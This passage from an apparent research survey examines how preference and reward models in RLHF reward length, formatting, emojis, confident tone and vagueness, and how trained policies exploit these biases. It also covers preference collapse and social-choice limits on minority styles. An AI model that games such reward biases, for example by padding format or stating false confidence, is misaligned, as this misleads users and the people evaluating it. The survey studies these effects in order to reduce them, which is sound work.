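But these results do not show that scalar models, or any other form, inherently favor a particular style. An ordinary scalar model reads the prompt and the whole answer, so it could in principle give the same scores as ODIN or ALBM. The redesigns change which preferences the model learns, but not which ones it can represent. They do this by adding an assumption that is not in the comparison data, that length is partly spurious. A developer who assumed the opposite could reverse the sign of the penalty and probably get longer answers from the same data.

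NormBT and the zero-average constraint would make a fairer test, because neither includes length. Researchers would need to train policies against each of them and against an ordinary model from the same training run, with the scores on a common scale. If answers still became shorter, the cause would be how the ordinary loss trains the model.

### Other surface traits

None of these experiments counted lists, headings, bold text or hedges in the policies' answers, so it is unknown whether other surface traits became more common once length no longer raised the reward. Chen and colleagues leave other kinds of exploitation to future work. The planted-phrase experiment covered one trait at a time and also did not check whether other traits replaced it.

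A scalar model that cannot reward length may reward lists instead. When LMSYS left length out of its regression on Arena votes, lists seemed to act as a proxy for it. A penalty on correlation with length would discourage this substitution if the lists made answers longer, but not if the policy used more bullets and headings in the same number of words.

The preference model can also learn a new shortcut. When Cai and colleagues trained it on the original comparisons plus only the new pairs built from chosen answers, it scored answers lower whenever the prompt contained a length limit, even if they obeyed the limit. Adding the pairs built from rejected answers prevented this, because in those pairs the prompt with the limit should score higher.

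## Formatting and hedging

In a public collection of 700,000 comparisons used to train several open preference models, only about one answer in 180 contains an emoji. When a trait is this rare, the preference model's design and starting point should have more influence on how it scores that trait than on how it scores length, which every answer has. Formatting and hedging are therefore good places to look for an effect of functional form, although researchers have studied them much less than length.

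### Which formats win

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares how often formatting appears in the winning and losing answers of four preference datasets. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, lists appeared in 38.8 percent of winning answers and 31.7 percent of losing ones, and bold text appeared in 7.6 percent of winning answers and 4.5 percent of losing ones. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, bold text appeared in 42.8 percent of winning answers and 16.8 percent of losing ones.

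They conclude that GPT-4 favors most kinds of formatting more than people do. These counts are weak evidence for that, because one answer in every AlpacaEval comparison comes from the same baseline model. If the baseline usually wins, the winning answers mostly reflect how that one model writes. They also conclude that GPT-4 favors emojis and links while people do not, but both were slightly more common in the winning answers in the human votes too.

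Formatted answers also tend to be longer, so counts cannot isolate the effect of format. For a more controlled test, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed a pattern from answers that contained it and had seven preference models compare the two versions. Each figure below is the percentage of 200 pairs in which the version with the pattern won, with ties counted as half.

| Preference model | Reads | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
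|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | both answers | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 |
| Generative judge (Skywork-Critic) | both answers | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 |
| Pairwise model (Llama 3) | both answers | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 |
| Bradley-Terry (FsfairX) | one answer | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, retrained against other biases | one answer | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 |
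| Scalar, combining several ratings (ArmoRM) | one answer | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 |
| DPO policy used as a scalar model | one answer | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 |

The three models that read both answers favoured every pattern. The four scalar models were much more mixed, and most of them disliked emojis.

The percentages measure how consistently a model prefers the formatted version, but not how strongly. A scalar model that added 0.01 to the score of any answer with bold text would reach 100 percent in this test, although such a small bonus would barely change a policy. The counterfactual tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues have the same limitation, because they also record only which version scores higher.

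The editing may also have inflated the preference for formatting. The plain version was always an edit of the formatted original, so a list flattened into clumsy prose could lose because the prose was clumsy. Bharadwaj and colleagues guard against this by comparing two rewrites. A language model adds the feature to an answer, then rewrites the result to remove it.

### A nearly matched pair

The pairwise model and the FsfairX model in the table come close to a matched comparison. They appear to be the ones that Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained in *RLHF Workflow* from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on the same mixture of public datasets. The learning rates and batch sizes differed. The training examples also may not match exactly, because RLHFlow, the project that released the pairwise model, lists its dataset under a different name.

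The two models had similar preferences on bold text but differed on almost every other pattern. The pairwise model chose the version with a list 25 percentage points more often than the Bradley-Terry model did, and it chose the version with emojis 70.5 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the Bradley-Terry model. With 200 pairs per pattern, these differences are too large to be sampling error, though retraining either model might give different results.

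The Bradley-Terry model is nearly as sensitive to formatting as the pairwise model. Averaged over the five patterns, its win rates are 27 points away from 50%, compared with 32 for the pairwise model. However, it penalizes some of the patterns that the pairwise model rewards.

The disagreement is more puzzling given the training data. Emojis appeared in 0.49 percent of the chosen answers and 0.61 percent of the rejected ones, and exclamation marks were also slightly more common in rejected answers. The Bradley-Terry model learned from these small differences to penalize both features consistently, while the pairwise model favored them.

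One possible explanation is that the pairwise model kept some of the preferences of the language model it started from. It answers by writing "A" or "B", which the Llama model could already do. Even without training as a preference model, the Llama model picked the better answer in 93.6 percent of the ordinary chat comparisons on RewardBench. A Bradley-Terry model gets a new final layer, so its initial scores don't reflect which answer is better. If this explanation is right, the difference comes from how the pairwise model outputs its choice, and a pairwise model with a new final layer might favor answers without emojis, as the Bradley-Terry model does.

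Dong and colleagues trained policies with only the Bradley-Terry model, partly because ranking many answers with a pairwise model takes far more computation. So this is evidence that preference models of different forms can learn different formatting preferences from nearly the same data, but it does not show how those differences would affect a trained policy.

### How little data it takes

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also tested how easily a scalar model learns a preference for formatting. They started with 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback and removed those that contained the pattern being tested. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the pattern and the rejected answer was the same text without it.

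| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version wins (%) | List version wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

Even 0.7 percent is at most about 500 pairs. They have such a large effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in the pattern, so the model can reduce its loss on them only by rewarding the pattern. The deletions also removed any examples that might have taught the opposite. In ordinary data, a formatted answer usually differs from the other answer in many other ways, and some formatted answers lose. A scalar model would therefore probably learn the same preference more slowly from ordinary votes.

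The paper also describes the 57.5 percent for bold in the first row as a significant bias that survived the deletions. That seems too strong, because a very similar deletion in a later experiment in the paper gave 49 percent. The difference could easily come from chance or small details of training.

### From the preference model to the policy

To test whether a policy learns these preferences, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues sampled five answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct for each of about 59,000 prompts. They had a preference model pick the best and worst answer to each prompt, then trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. They did this with four scalar preference models: one trained without formatted examples, one with extra bold pairs, one with extra list pairs, and one with both.

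All four policies used more bold text and lists than the starting model. The extra bold pairs led to more bold text, as expected. But formatting also increased with the preference model trained without formatted examples, so cleaning the data was not enough to prevent it. That preference model may have rewarded something that tends to accompany formatting, such as length or covering several points.

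Best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, can change formatting without any training. Suppose 30 percent of a policy's answers contain a list, all its answers are equally good, and the preference model gives lists a tiny bonus. The highest-scoring of eight answers will then contain a list 94 percent of the time, because the chance that none of the eight has one is $0.7^8$, or about 6 percent. A tiny bonus matters less when answers differ in quality. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues report that best-of-n sampling exploits format biases in practice.

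Training on fresh answers increased formatting more than training on a fixed set. One experiment started from a model that used less formatting and compared a single pass of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds of 20,000, in which the latest policy wrote the answers for each round. After one round, the policy trained on fresh answers used about as much formatting as the single-pass policy did after all 60,000 prompts, and by the end it used much more. PPO also produced more formatting than the single pass of DPO.

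They attribute the extra formatting to exploration, since a policy that writes more lists gives the preference model more lists to reward. However, they also replaced the reference policy after each round, so the KL penalty no longer held the policy near its original style. PPO's initial KL coefficient was also lower, at 0.01 compared with 0.1 for DPO. Either difference could account for some of the extra formatting.

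None of these policies learned from a pairwise or general preference model. The three models in the table that take both answers as input all favored emojis, so it is reasonable to predict that policies trained against them would use more emojis than policies trained against the scalar models. The table cannot confirm this because it does not measure how strongly each model rewards an emoji.

### Taking format out of the score

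Format bias can also change when the data and the scalar form stay the same. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues adapted the two-output design of *ODIN*, using the number of bold words or list items in an answer instead of its length.

Bold text is harder to handle than length because it is rare. Many training batches contain none, which makes the correlation between score and bold text unstable or undefined. One solution has been to group the pairs that contain bold text and skip the correlation penalty in batches without any.

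| Training method | Bold version wins (%) | List version wins (%) | Mean of four RewardBench categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scalar model | 89.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| Two outputs, with grouping | 50.5 | 53.0 | 85.7 |
| Ordinary model, formatted pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 78.4 |

The redesign removed nearly all of the measured bias without reducing accuracy. Deleting the formatted pairs removed as much bias but discarded 57 percent of the data, and accuracy fell by six points. As with the length-corrected models, the improvement came from training the model to discount a specified feature. No policy was trained with the redesigned model, so its effect on a policy's formatting is unknown.

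### Judging distracting features one answer at a time

A researcher can use a language model as a judge without further training and prompt it either to score one answer or to compare two. Because only the prompt changes, this isolates the effect of reading both answers better than any comparison of separately trained models.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* tested four open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges. For each pair of answers, a second language model was told to make the losing answer sound more assertive, more elaborate or more agreeable without changing the facts. The judges then evaluated the pair again. The rewritten answer won about 35 percent of pairwise comparisons but only 9 percent of comparisons based on separate scores. The rates were similar for all three kinds of rewrite and for small and large judges.

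Some of these reversals may have been justified, if the rewriting made an answer clearer. A neutral rewrite would have shown how often any rewording changes the verdict. Clearer answers don't explain the gap between the two methods as easily, because a real improvement should also have raised the separate scores.

A second test used pairs in which both answers followed every formatting instruction in the prompt, and the judges had to consider only those instructions. When the judges scored each answer separately, the scores tied in 85 to 93 percent of cases. When they compared the two answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent, although they had that option. Part of this gap comes from the test design, because two answers that both deserve 7 out of 7 will naturally tie. Still, if a judge almost never declares a tie, tone can decide which answer wins, as can length.

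*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park et al., 2024) found that comparing answers also has advantages. It used ordinary answer pairs from MT-Bench and adversarial pairs in which the more attractive answer fails to follow the instruction. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

| Judge | Adversarial pairs, scored separately (%) | Adversarial pairs, compared (%) | Ordinary pairs, scored separately (%) | Ordinary pairs, compared (%) |
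|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Separate scoring did better than comparison on adversarial pairs, in which one answer was designed to mislead the judge, but worse on ordinary pairs. Its lead on adversarial pairs shrank to about two points with GPT-4o, the most accurate judge on those pairs, so comparison's weakness there may be smaller for today's models. The disadvantage of separate scoring on ordinary pairs is probably exaggerated, because the judges scored those pairs in whole numbers, which often tie even when people prefer one answer.

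When the judges that compared two answers chose the wrong one, their explanations often described its faults correctly. Jeong and colleagues found this in 64 of the 100 mistaken verdicts they examined. They then had the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing the two, which raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 68.0 to 78.1 percent. The same kind of analysis with both answers in the prompt raised accuracy only to 68.7 percent. Analysing the answers together therefore seems to cause many of the errors.

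Training may change this. When Song and colleagues trained both kinds of judge on the same human comparisons, the comparing judge was less influenced by style. A trained judge can learn from the labels that attractive answers often lose, whereas a prompted judge relies on its existing biases.

### Useful and empty hedges

A hedge is useful when it tells the reader which claims to doubt. "Exercise lowers blood pressure, and it may also protect memory, though the evidence for that is weaker" separates a firm claim from a doubtful one, while "Exercise may help some people in some cases, though everyone is different" does not. A preference model that penalised only vague hedges like the second would improve the policy's answers, but penalising every "may" would make them misleading.

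If the policy states its confidence as a number, two measures help separate these cases. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, computed over groups of answers with similar stated confidence. AUC is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, with ties counted as half, so a policy that hedges everything equally gets 0.5, the same as one that assigns confidence at random.

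Some of the pressure against hedging comes from human annotators. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that annotators in RLHF datasets are biased against uncertain language, and warned that the problem will remain whichever training method developers use. Changing the form of the preference model should not remove it either, since any model that fits the annotators' choices well will learn to give uncertain language lower scores.

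Preference models can also reward stated confidence regardless of answer quality. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to otherwise identical answers. Two scalar models, including ArmoRM from the formatting test, consistently gave higher scores to the answers with the higher number. This is reasonable for good answers, but both models did the same for answers that people had rejected.

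PPO then made the policies' stated confidence a poorer guide to whether their answers were right. Across six question sets and two base models, calibration error generally rose and AUC generally fell, even though accuracy usually improved.

### Can a scalar model reward honest doubt?

A scalar model reads the whole answer, so nothing in its form prevents it from rewarding confidence in a good answer and doubt in a bad one. Leng and colleagues trained one to do so. They attached a random high score $h$ and a random low score $l$ to each answer and fine-tuned an existing Bradley-Terry model with the loss

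$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,h) - r(y_w,l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y_l,l) - r(y_l,h)\big)$$

The first term favours high confidence on the chosen answer $y_w$, and the second favours low confidence on the rejected answer $y_l$. On a set of school mathematics problems, a Llama policy trained with this model had a calibration error 6.4 points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher than one trained with ordinary PPO. The method needs no new human labels, but it assumes that rejected answers are wrong, and people often reject correct answers for other reasons.

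Their second method leaves the preference model unchanged and adjusts the reward:

$$\text{reward} = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the answer's score with the confidence line removed, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, an answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 with a confidence of 0.9 and 1.4 with a confidence of 0.2. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 with a confidence of 0.9 and 0.6 with a confidence of 0.2. This method also improved calibration, which shows that a policy's expressed confidence can change a great deal while the preference model and its data stay the same.

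Neither method gives the policy a reason to be moderately confident. The second method's reward is linear in $s$, so the policy does best by stating full confidence whenever an answer is likely to beat the average, even slightly, and no confidence otherwise. A reward of $-(s-c)^2$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, would fix this. If the policy is right 70 percent of the time, its expected reward is highest at a confidence of 0.7. Computing this reward requires knowing whether answers are correct, which preference data do not record.

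A stated confidence score is also only a rough substitute for ordinary hedging, because a policy could learn to write "Confidence: 3" when asked without making its prose any less assertive.

### Vagueness, jargon and flattery

Vague answers can do well even when hedged ones do not. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness on 100 questions, mostly about language technology research, where readers need specifics. Both the scalar models and the commercial pairwise judges chose the vague version more often than people did. One reason they suggest is that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so annotators may penalise them less. If so, a judge that looks for errors could also encourage vagueness, since it would find few in a vague answer.

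The scalar models also exaggerated a weak preference for jargon. In the training data, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4 percent of the time. In the test, the trained models preferred the jargon version much more often than people did.

To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the data. They rewrote rejected answers to make them vaguer, more technical or more flattering, and fine-tuned the scalar models to prefer the original chosen answers. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon. On flattery it rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent, because the models already favoured flattery less than people did and the new examples made them favour it even less.

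These tests do not vary the functional form while holding the data fixed, so the preference for vagueness found with both forms suggests only that neither form reliably prevents it.

### What a forced choice might do to hedging

The technical report for Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a system in which the model compares pairs of its own answers to open-ended prompts using written criteria. The report warns that this may favour confident answers even to ambiguous questions, because the criteria discourage disclaimers and reward a single clear recommendation. This effect comes from the wording of the criteria, so a judge that scored answers one at a time by the same criteria would probably discourage hedging too.

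There is still reason to expect the form of the judgment to matter. Suppose a policy writes eight answers that are all wrong in the same way, four of them assertive and four hedged. When comparing an assertive answer with a hedged one, a pairwise judge that fails to call a tie picks the assertive one 70 percent of the time. The assertive answers then have an average win rate of 0.6 and the hedged ones 0.4, which GRPO rescales to +1 and −1, so the policy learns to sound sure of a mistake. A judge that rates each answer separately can give all eight a 2 out of 7, in which case the policy learns nothing from the difference in tone.

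Detailed ratings could go further and reward a well-placed caveat directly. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a pairwise label does not identify which criteria each answer met. If one criterion is "admits that the evidence is weak", separate ratings can withhold credit from both answers when neither meets it, while a comparison only records which answer won. But replacing comparisons with ratings also changes the data, so an experiment that did this would not isolate the effect of the preference model's functional form.

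The predicted advantage comes from coarse ratings and may not extend to scalar models in general. A Bradley-Terry model outputs continuous scores, so two different answers almost never tie. If it scores the assertive answers 0.01 higher, GRPO again turns the difference into +1 and −1. But coarse ratings also give no reward for a useful caveat that improves an answer by less than a full point.

None of the experiments on confidence and hedging described here test this prediction on a trained policy. The closest evidence is the assertiveness test in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, which changed only the judging method. However, it measured the judges' verdicts rather than the answers of a policy trained on them.

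## Diversity and the loss of minority styles

Diversity can mean three things. Variety within a prompt is how much the policy's answers to the same prompt differ. Variety across prompts is how much the policy's style changes from one prompt to another. Minority share is how often the policy writes in a style that only a minority of readers prefer.

A policy can have one of these without the others. Suppose it always answers the exercise question with a numbered list but picks different benefits each time. Its answers to that prompt vary in content. If it also writes condolence letters as lists, its style hardly varies across prompts, and readers who prefer prose never get any.

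### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for training that virtually eliminates a minority preference. They show that this can happen even if the preference model is perfect. Under the KL-penalised objective described earlier, if a share $p$ of people prefer long answers to short ones, the best policy satisfies

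$$\text{odds of a long answer} = \text{reference odds} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows the resulting share of long answers when 60 percent of people prefer them.

| Long answers from the reference policy | After training, beta = 1 | After training, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

The policy matches the 60–40 split only when the reference policy is evenly divided and beta is 1. A smaller beta exaggerates the majority's preference, and an uneven reference policy shifts the split toward the responses it already makes more likely. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the reference policy's influence.

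### A penalty that preserves the split

Xiao and colleagues then look for a penalty that would make the policy match people's preferences. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of answer $i$ and $r_i$ its Bradley-Terry score. The aim is to find a function $R$ such that maximising

$$\sum_i \pi_i\big(r_i + R(\pi_i)\big)$$

gives the preference-matching policy, $\pi_i = e^{r_i}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$. With two answers, this policy writes each one exactly as often as people choose it over the other.

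At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must make no difference, so $r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i)$ must be the same for every answer. For the preference-matching policy, $r_i$ equals $\log \pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives

$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\log \pi + c$$

The left side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating and dividing by $\pi$ gives

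$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The last two terms add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so they don't affect which policy is optimal. The average of $-\log \pi$ is the policy's entropy. The objective therefore becomes the average score plus the entropy, each with a weight of 1. In the example, the score gap of 0.405 produces 60 percent long answers, whatever the reference policy wrote.

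The reference policy also kept the text readable, so removing it causes a practical problem. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 sensible answers that score 5 and a billion nonsensical strings that score −5. Each sensible answer is about 22,000 times as likely as each nonsensical one, but the nonsensical strings are so numerous that they make up 98 percent of the output. Something similar happened in practice. One policy, based on the small model OPT-1.3B, had a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each token is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Another, based on Llama-2-7B, repeated "thank" over and over.

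Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version. It rewards entropy only where the reference policy's probability is above a threshold, alpha, and applies the KL penalty elsewhere. They define the threshold for whole answers, but hardly any answer of normal length has a probability as high as 0.1, so they presumably applied it token by token.

Their experiments used about 112,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and the same scalar preference model for both penalties. These are the results for Llama-2-7B with beta at 1. "Mismatch" measures how far the policy's relative probabilities for two answers differ from the preference model's, and is zero if they match.

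| Penalty | Mismatch | Mean length (tokens) | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 2.23 | 108 | 1.05 | 4.82 |
| Conditional, alpha 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 0.96 | 5.08 |
| Conditional, alpha 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 0.79 | 5.64 |
| Conditional, alpha 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 0.56 | 10.73 |

The conditional penalty reduced the mismatch but more than doubled the length of the answers. Entropy went down, even though the penalty is supposed to encourage it. Both changes appeared in all 18 settings across the two base models.

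One possible explanation is that the entropy figures are averages per token, since values near 1 would be implausibly low for whole answers. The objective rewards the entropy of the whole answer, which usually grows with length. Multiplying per-token entropy by answer length gives about 113 for the KL policy and 201 for the policy with alpha at 0.3. So the alpha policy may have gained entropy by writing more, even though each token became more predictable. A penalty meant to protect minority preferences can therefore cause style drift itself.

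### Should a policy match the split?

Preference matching applies to individual answers, but readers care about styles, and a style can include any number of answers. Suppose 1,000 possible answers are long and 10 are short, and people prefer any long answer to any short one 60 percent of the time. The preference-matching policy writes long answers 99 percent of the time, because there are many more of them.

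The same problem affects the evidence for collapse. Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt and found that the reference policy often gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suggest that differences in length may explain this. If each token has a probability of one half, an answer with 20 extra tokens is about a million times less likely. The policy may still write long answers often, because there are far more possible long answers than short ones.

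Matching the split can also satisfy fewer people than always following the majority. If 60 percent of readers want long answers and the policy doesn't know who is asking, always writing long answers satisfies 60 percent of them, while writing long answers 60 percent of the time satisfies only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Matching is easier to justify when the same person asks many times and values variety, or when a single view would mislead people about the range of opinion. It makes little sense for factual questions, and Xiao and colleagues limit their requirement to prompts that have no single correct answer.

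Preference data may not show whether a minority exists. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a population of indifferent people can produce the same votes as one divided between two strong opposing preferences. If each annotator makes only one comparison, no preference model can distinguish these populations. Two comparisons per annotator, along with some assumptions about the structure of preferences, make it possible to identify the different types of annotator.

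Developers can also discard minority preferences before they train the preference model. According to Halpern and colleagues, many pipelines keep only the majority's choice when a pair receives several votes. A 60–40 split then produces the same label as a unanimous vote, whatever the form of the preference model.

### When preferences form a circle

The argument that general preference models protect diversity depends on cycles. Suppose people prefer lists to plain prose, plain prose to chatty prose, and chatty prose to lists, each 70 percent of the time. The reference policy writes each style a third of the time. (If every reader ranked the styles consistently, the three rates could average at most 67 percent, so some readers here must have circular preferences of their own.)

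If the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model gives every style the same score, so the scores give no incentive to move the policy away from the reference policy.

Now suppose the data contain four times as many comparisons between lists and plain prose as between either of the other pairs. The fitted model must predict the correct total number of wins for each style. Chatty prose wins 70 percent of one set of comparisons and 30 percent of another set of the same size, so its score must be halfway between the other two. If $d$ is the gap between neighbouring scores, the condition for lists is

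$$4\,\sigma(2d) + \sigma(d) = 4(0.7) + 0.3 = 3.1$$

This gives $d \approx 0.27$, so lists lead chatty prose by 0.27 and plain prose by about 0.55. At a beta of 0.1, these small gaps change the policy substantially.

| Style | Bradley-Terry, equal comparisons | Bradley-Terry, unequal comparisons | Nash policy, either dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 33% | 93% | 33% |
| Chatty prose | 33% | 6% | 33% |
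| Plain prose | 33% | 0.4% | 33% |

The preferences are symmetric, so lists gain only because of which comparisons the data include. The fitted model predicts that lists beat chatty prose 57 percent of the time, but they actually lose 70 percent of the time.

The unregularised Nash policy uses each style a third of the time, because an opponent could exploit any other mixture. If it wrote too many lists, for example, an opponent could win more often with chatty prose. How often each pair appears in the data doesn't matter, provided the general preference model learns all three probabilities correctly. This may be difficult for rare pairs.

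Unequal comparisons like these arise easily. If the answers sampled for comparison include four lists and four pieces of plain prose for every piece of chatty prose, random pairing produces the same four-to-one ratio. A well-fitted Bradley-Terry model reproduces each answer's average win rate against the sampled answers, which voting theorists call the Borda score. Here, the Borda scores are 57 percent for lists, 50 for chatty prose and 43 for plain prose. Adding paraphrases of an answer can therefore change the scores of other answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that corrects for this by giving less weight to answers with many near-duplicates.

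A KL penalty pulls the Nash policy back toward the reference policy. If the reference policy wrote 60 percent lists, 20 percent plain prose and 20 percent chatty prose, the equilibrium at a beta of 0.1 would be 45 percent lists, 18 percent plain prose and 37 percent chatty prose. That is more balanced than the reference policy, but far from equal thirds.

### Equilibrium shares are not population shares

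The equal thirds come from the symmetry of the example. Suppose instead that 35 percent of readers rank lists first, then plain prose, then chatty prose, and 10 percent rank lists first, then chatty prose, then plain prose. Another 20 percent rank plain prose first, then chatty prose, then lists, and the remaining 35 percent rank chatty prose first, then lists, then plain prose. Then 80 percent of readers prefer lists to plain prose, 55 percent prefer plain prose to chatty prose, and 55 percent prefer chatty prose to lists.

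The Nash policy writes 75 percent of its answers in chatty prose, 12.5 percent as lists and 12.5 percent in plain prose, even though lists are the favourite of 45 percent of readers. The share of chatty prose is high because it has to offset the large advantage of lists over plain prose. The policy therefore keeps all three styles, but not in proportion to how many readers prefer each one.

### When one style beats all the others

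An unregularised Nash policy also collapses to a single style when a clear majority of readers prefers that style to each alternative. Suppose 55 percent of readers like lists best, then short paragraphs, then unbroken prose. The other 45 percent like short paragraphs best, then unbroken prose, then lists. Lists beat each alternative by 55 to 45, so the policy writes only lists, even though almost half the readers like them least.

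A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons scores short paragraphs highest, by about 0.53. With a beta of 0.1 and a reference policy that produces each style equally often, the trained policy writes short paragraphs more than 99 percent of the time. They are the minority's favourite style and the majority's second choice. This result reflects a general tendency of Borda scores to favour compromises over answers that divide opinion. Halpern and colleagues also mention the common criticism that this can reward bland answers.

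Neither policy produces any variety here, but the scalar model serves the minority better. At the same beta, the KL-regularised Nash policy would be more mixed, writing 55 percent lists, 41 percent short paragraphs and 4 percent unbroken prose. This variety comes from the KL penalty and the win-rate scale, because these preferences contain no cycle.

The Nash policy can also settle on a single answer when some answers form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* gives an example in which three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats them 53, 52 and 51 percent of the time, so the Nash policy writes only the fourth. If no two answers tie, the policy is a mixture exactly when no answer beats all the others.

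The same paper argues that such winners should be rare. It assumes that each annotator ranks the possible answers at random, with fixed weights that make some answers more likely to rank highly. As the number of answers grows, the chance that one of them beats all the others falls toward zero. With three annotators, it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers.

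It is unclear how well this result applies to style. The random rankings treat every answer as a separate option, but many real answers are paraphrases of one another, and people may have consistent preferences between styles. A Nash policy could mix hundreds of answers that are all numbered lists, which would be diverse in the mathematical sense but ignore everyone who prefers prose.

### What social choice theory guarantees

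*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that the unregularised Nash policy is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a random choice among the options that no other random choice beats on average. One advantage of maximal lotteries is that adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't change the probabilities of the others. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still change the result, however close they are to the original.

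Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study games that replace the preference probability $P$ with some function of it, $\Psi(P)$. They ask which functions are Smith consistent. The Smith set is the smallest group of answers in which every member beats every answer outside the group, and a Smith-consistent method uses only answers from this set. For functions that are continuous at one half, the conditions are

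$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12) \quad\text{and}\quad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \text{ for } t < \tfrac12$$

Both the probability and the log-odds satisfy these conditions. A judge that outputs only the winner also satisfies them, although its scores jump at one half and this case needs a separate proof.

Smith consistency protects variety only within the top group, called the Smith set. It prevents the policy from choosing arbitrarily between tied or circular majorities, but it doesn't protect a minority that loses every vote, as in the 55–45 example, where the Smith set contains only lists.

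The form of the preference model matters here because the first condition requires the probabilities for the two orders of a comparison to add up to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several pairwise models in use don't ensure this, including the ones in the papers that introduced Nash learning and SPPO. GPM and pairwise models averaged over both orders do ensure it.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth function of the pairwise preferences can make the Nash policy match the population's split in general. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and one answer has the highest score, that answer beats every other, so the policy collapses onto it whether the payoff is the probability or the log-odds. They find a payoff that produces a match, but it depends on the total number of possible answers, which is enormous and unknown.

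This result assumes that the players receive only the payoff. The equilibrium matches the split if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the payoff is the log-odds, and both players also receive the entropy bonus that Xiao and colleagues derived. So whether the policy matches the split depends more on the regulariser than on whether the preference model is scalar or general.

Halpern and colleagues describe another guarantee about average welfare. Suppose annotators differ in how satisfied they are with each answer, and their choices follow their satisfaction more closely as a parameter $\eta$ increases. For large $\eta$, the best possible policy provides at most about $\eta/2$ times as much average satisfaction as the Nash policy. For an unregularised Bradley-Terry policy, the worst-case ratio is at least about $\eta$. These bounds favour Nash learning, but a minority can still be dissatisfied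 when average satisfaction is high.

### Several scores instead of one

Another way to serve minorities is to use several preference models instead of one. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a group of scalar models whose combined choices match the population's votes. In the 55–45 example, one model with 55 percent of the weight could score lists higher, and another with 45 percent could score short paragraphs higher. Training a separate policy against each model and choosing between the policies at random in these proportions would preserve both styles. If the developer knew which group a user belonged to, they could use that group's policy instead of choosing at random.

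Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, show that ordinary comparisons contain preferences that a single score can miss. For each of about 550,000 comparisons, they computed the difference between the internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers. They then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these differences vary, and used each direction as a separate scoring layer. As a baseline, they trained a single scoring layer on the same comparisons and representations.

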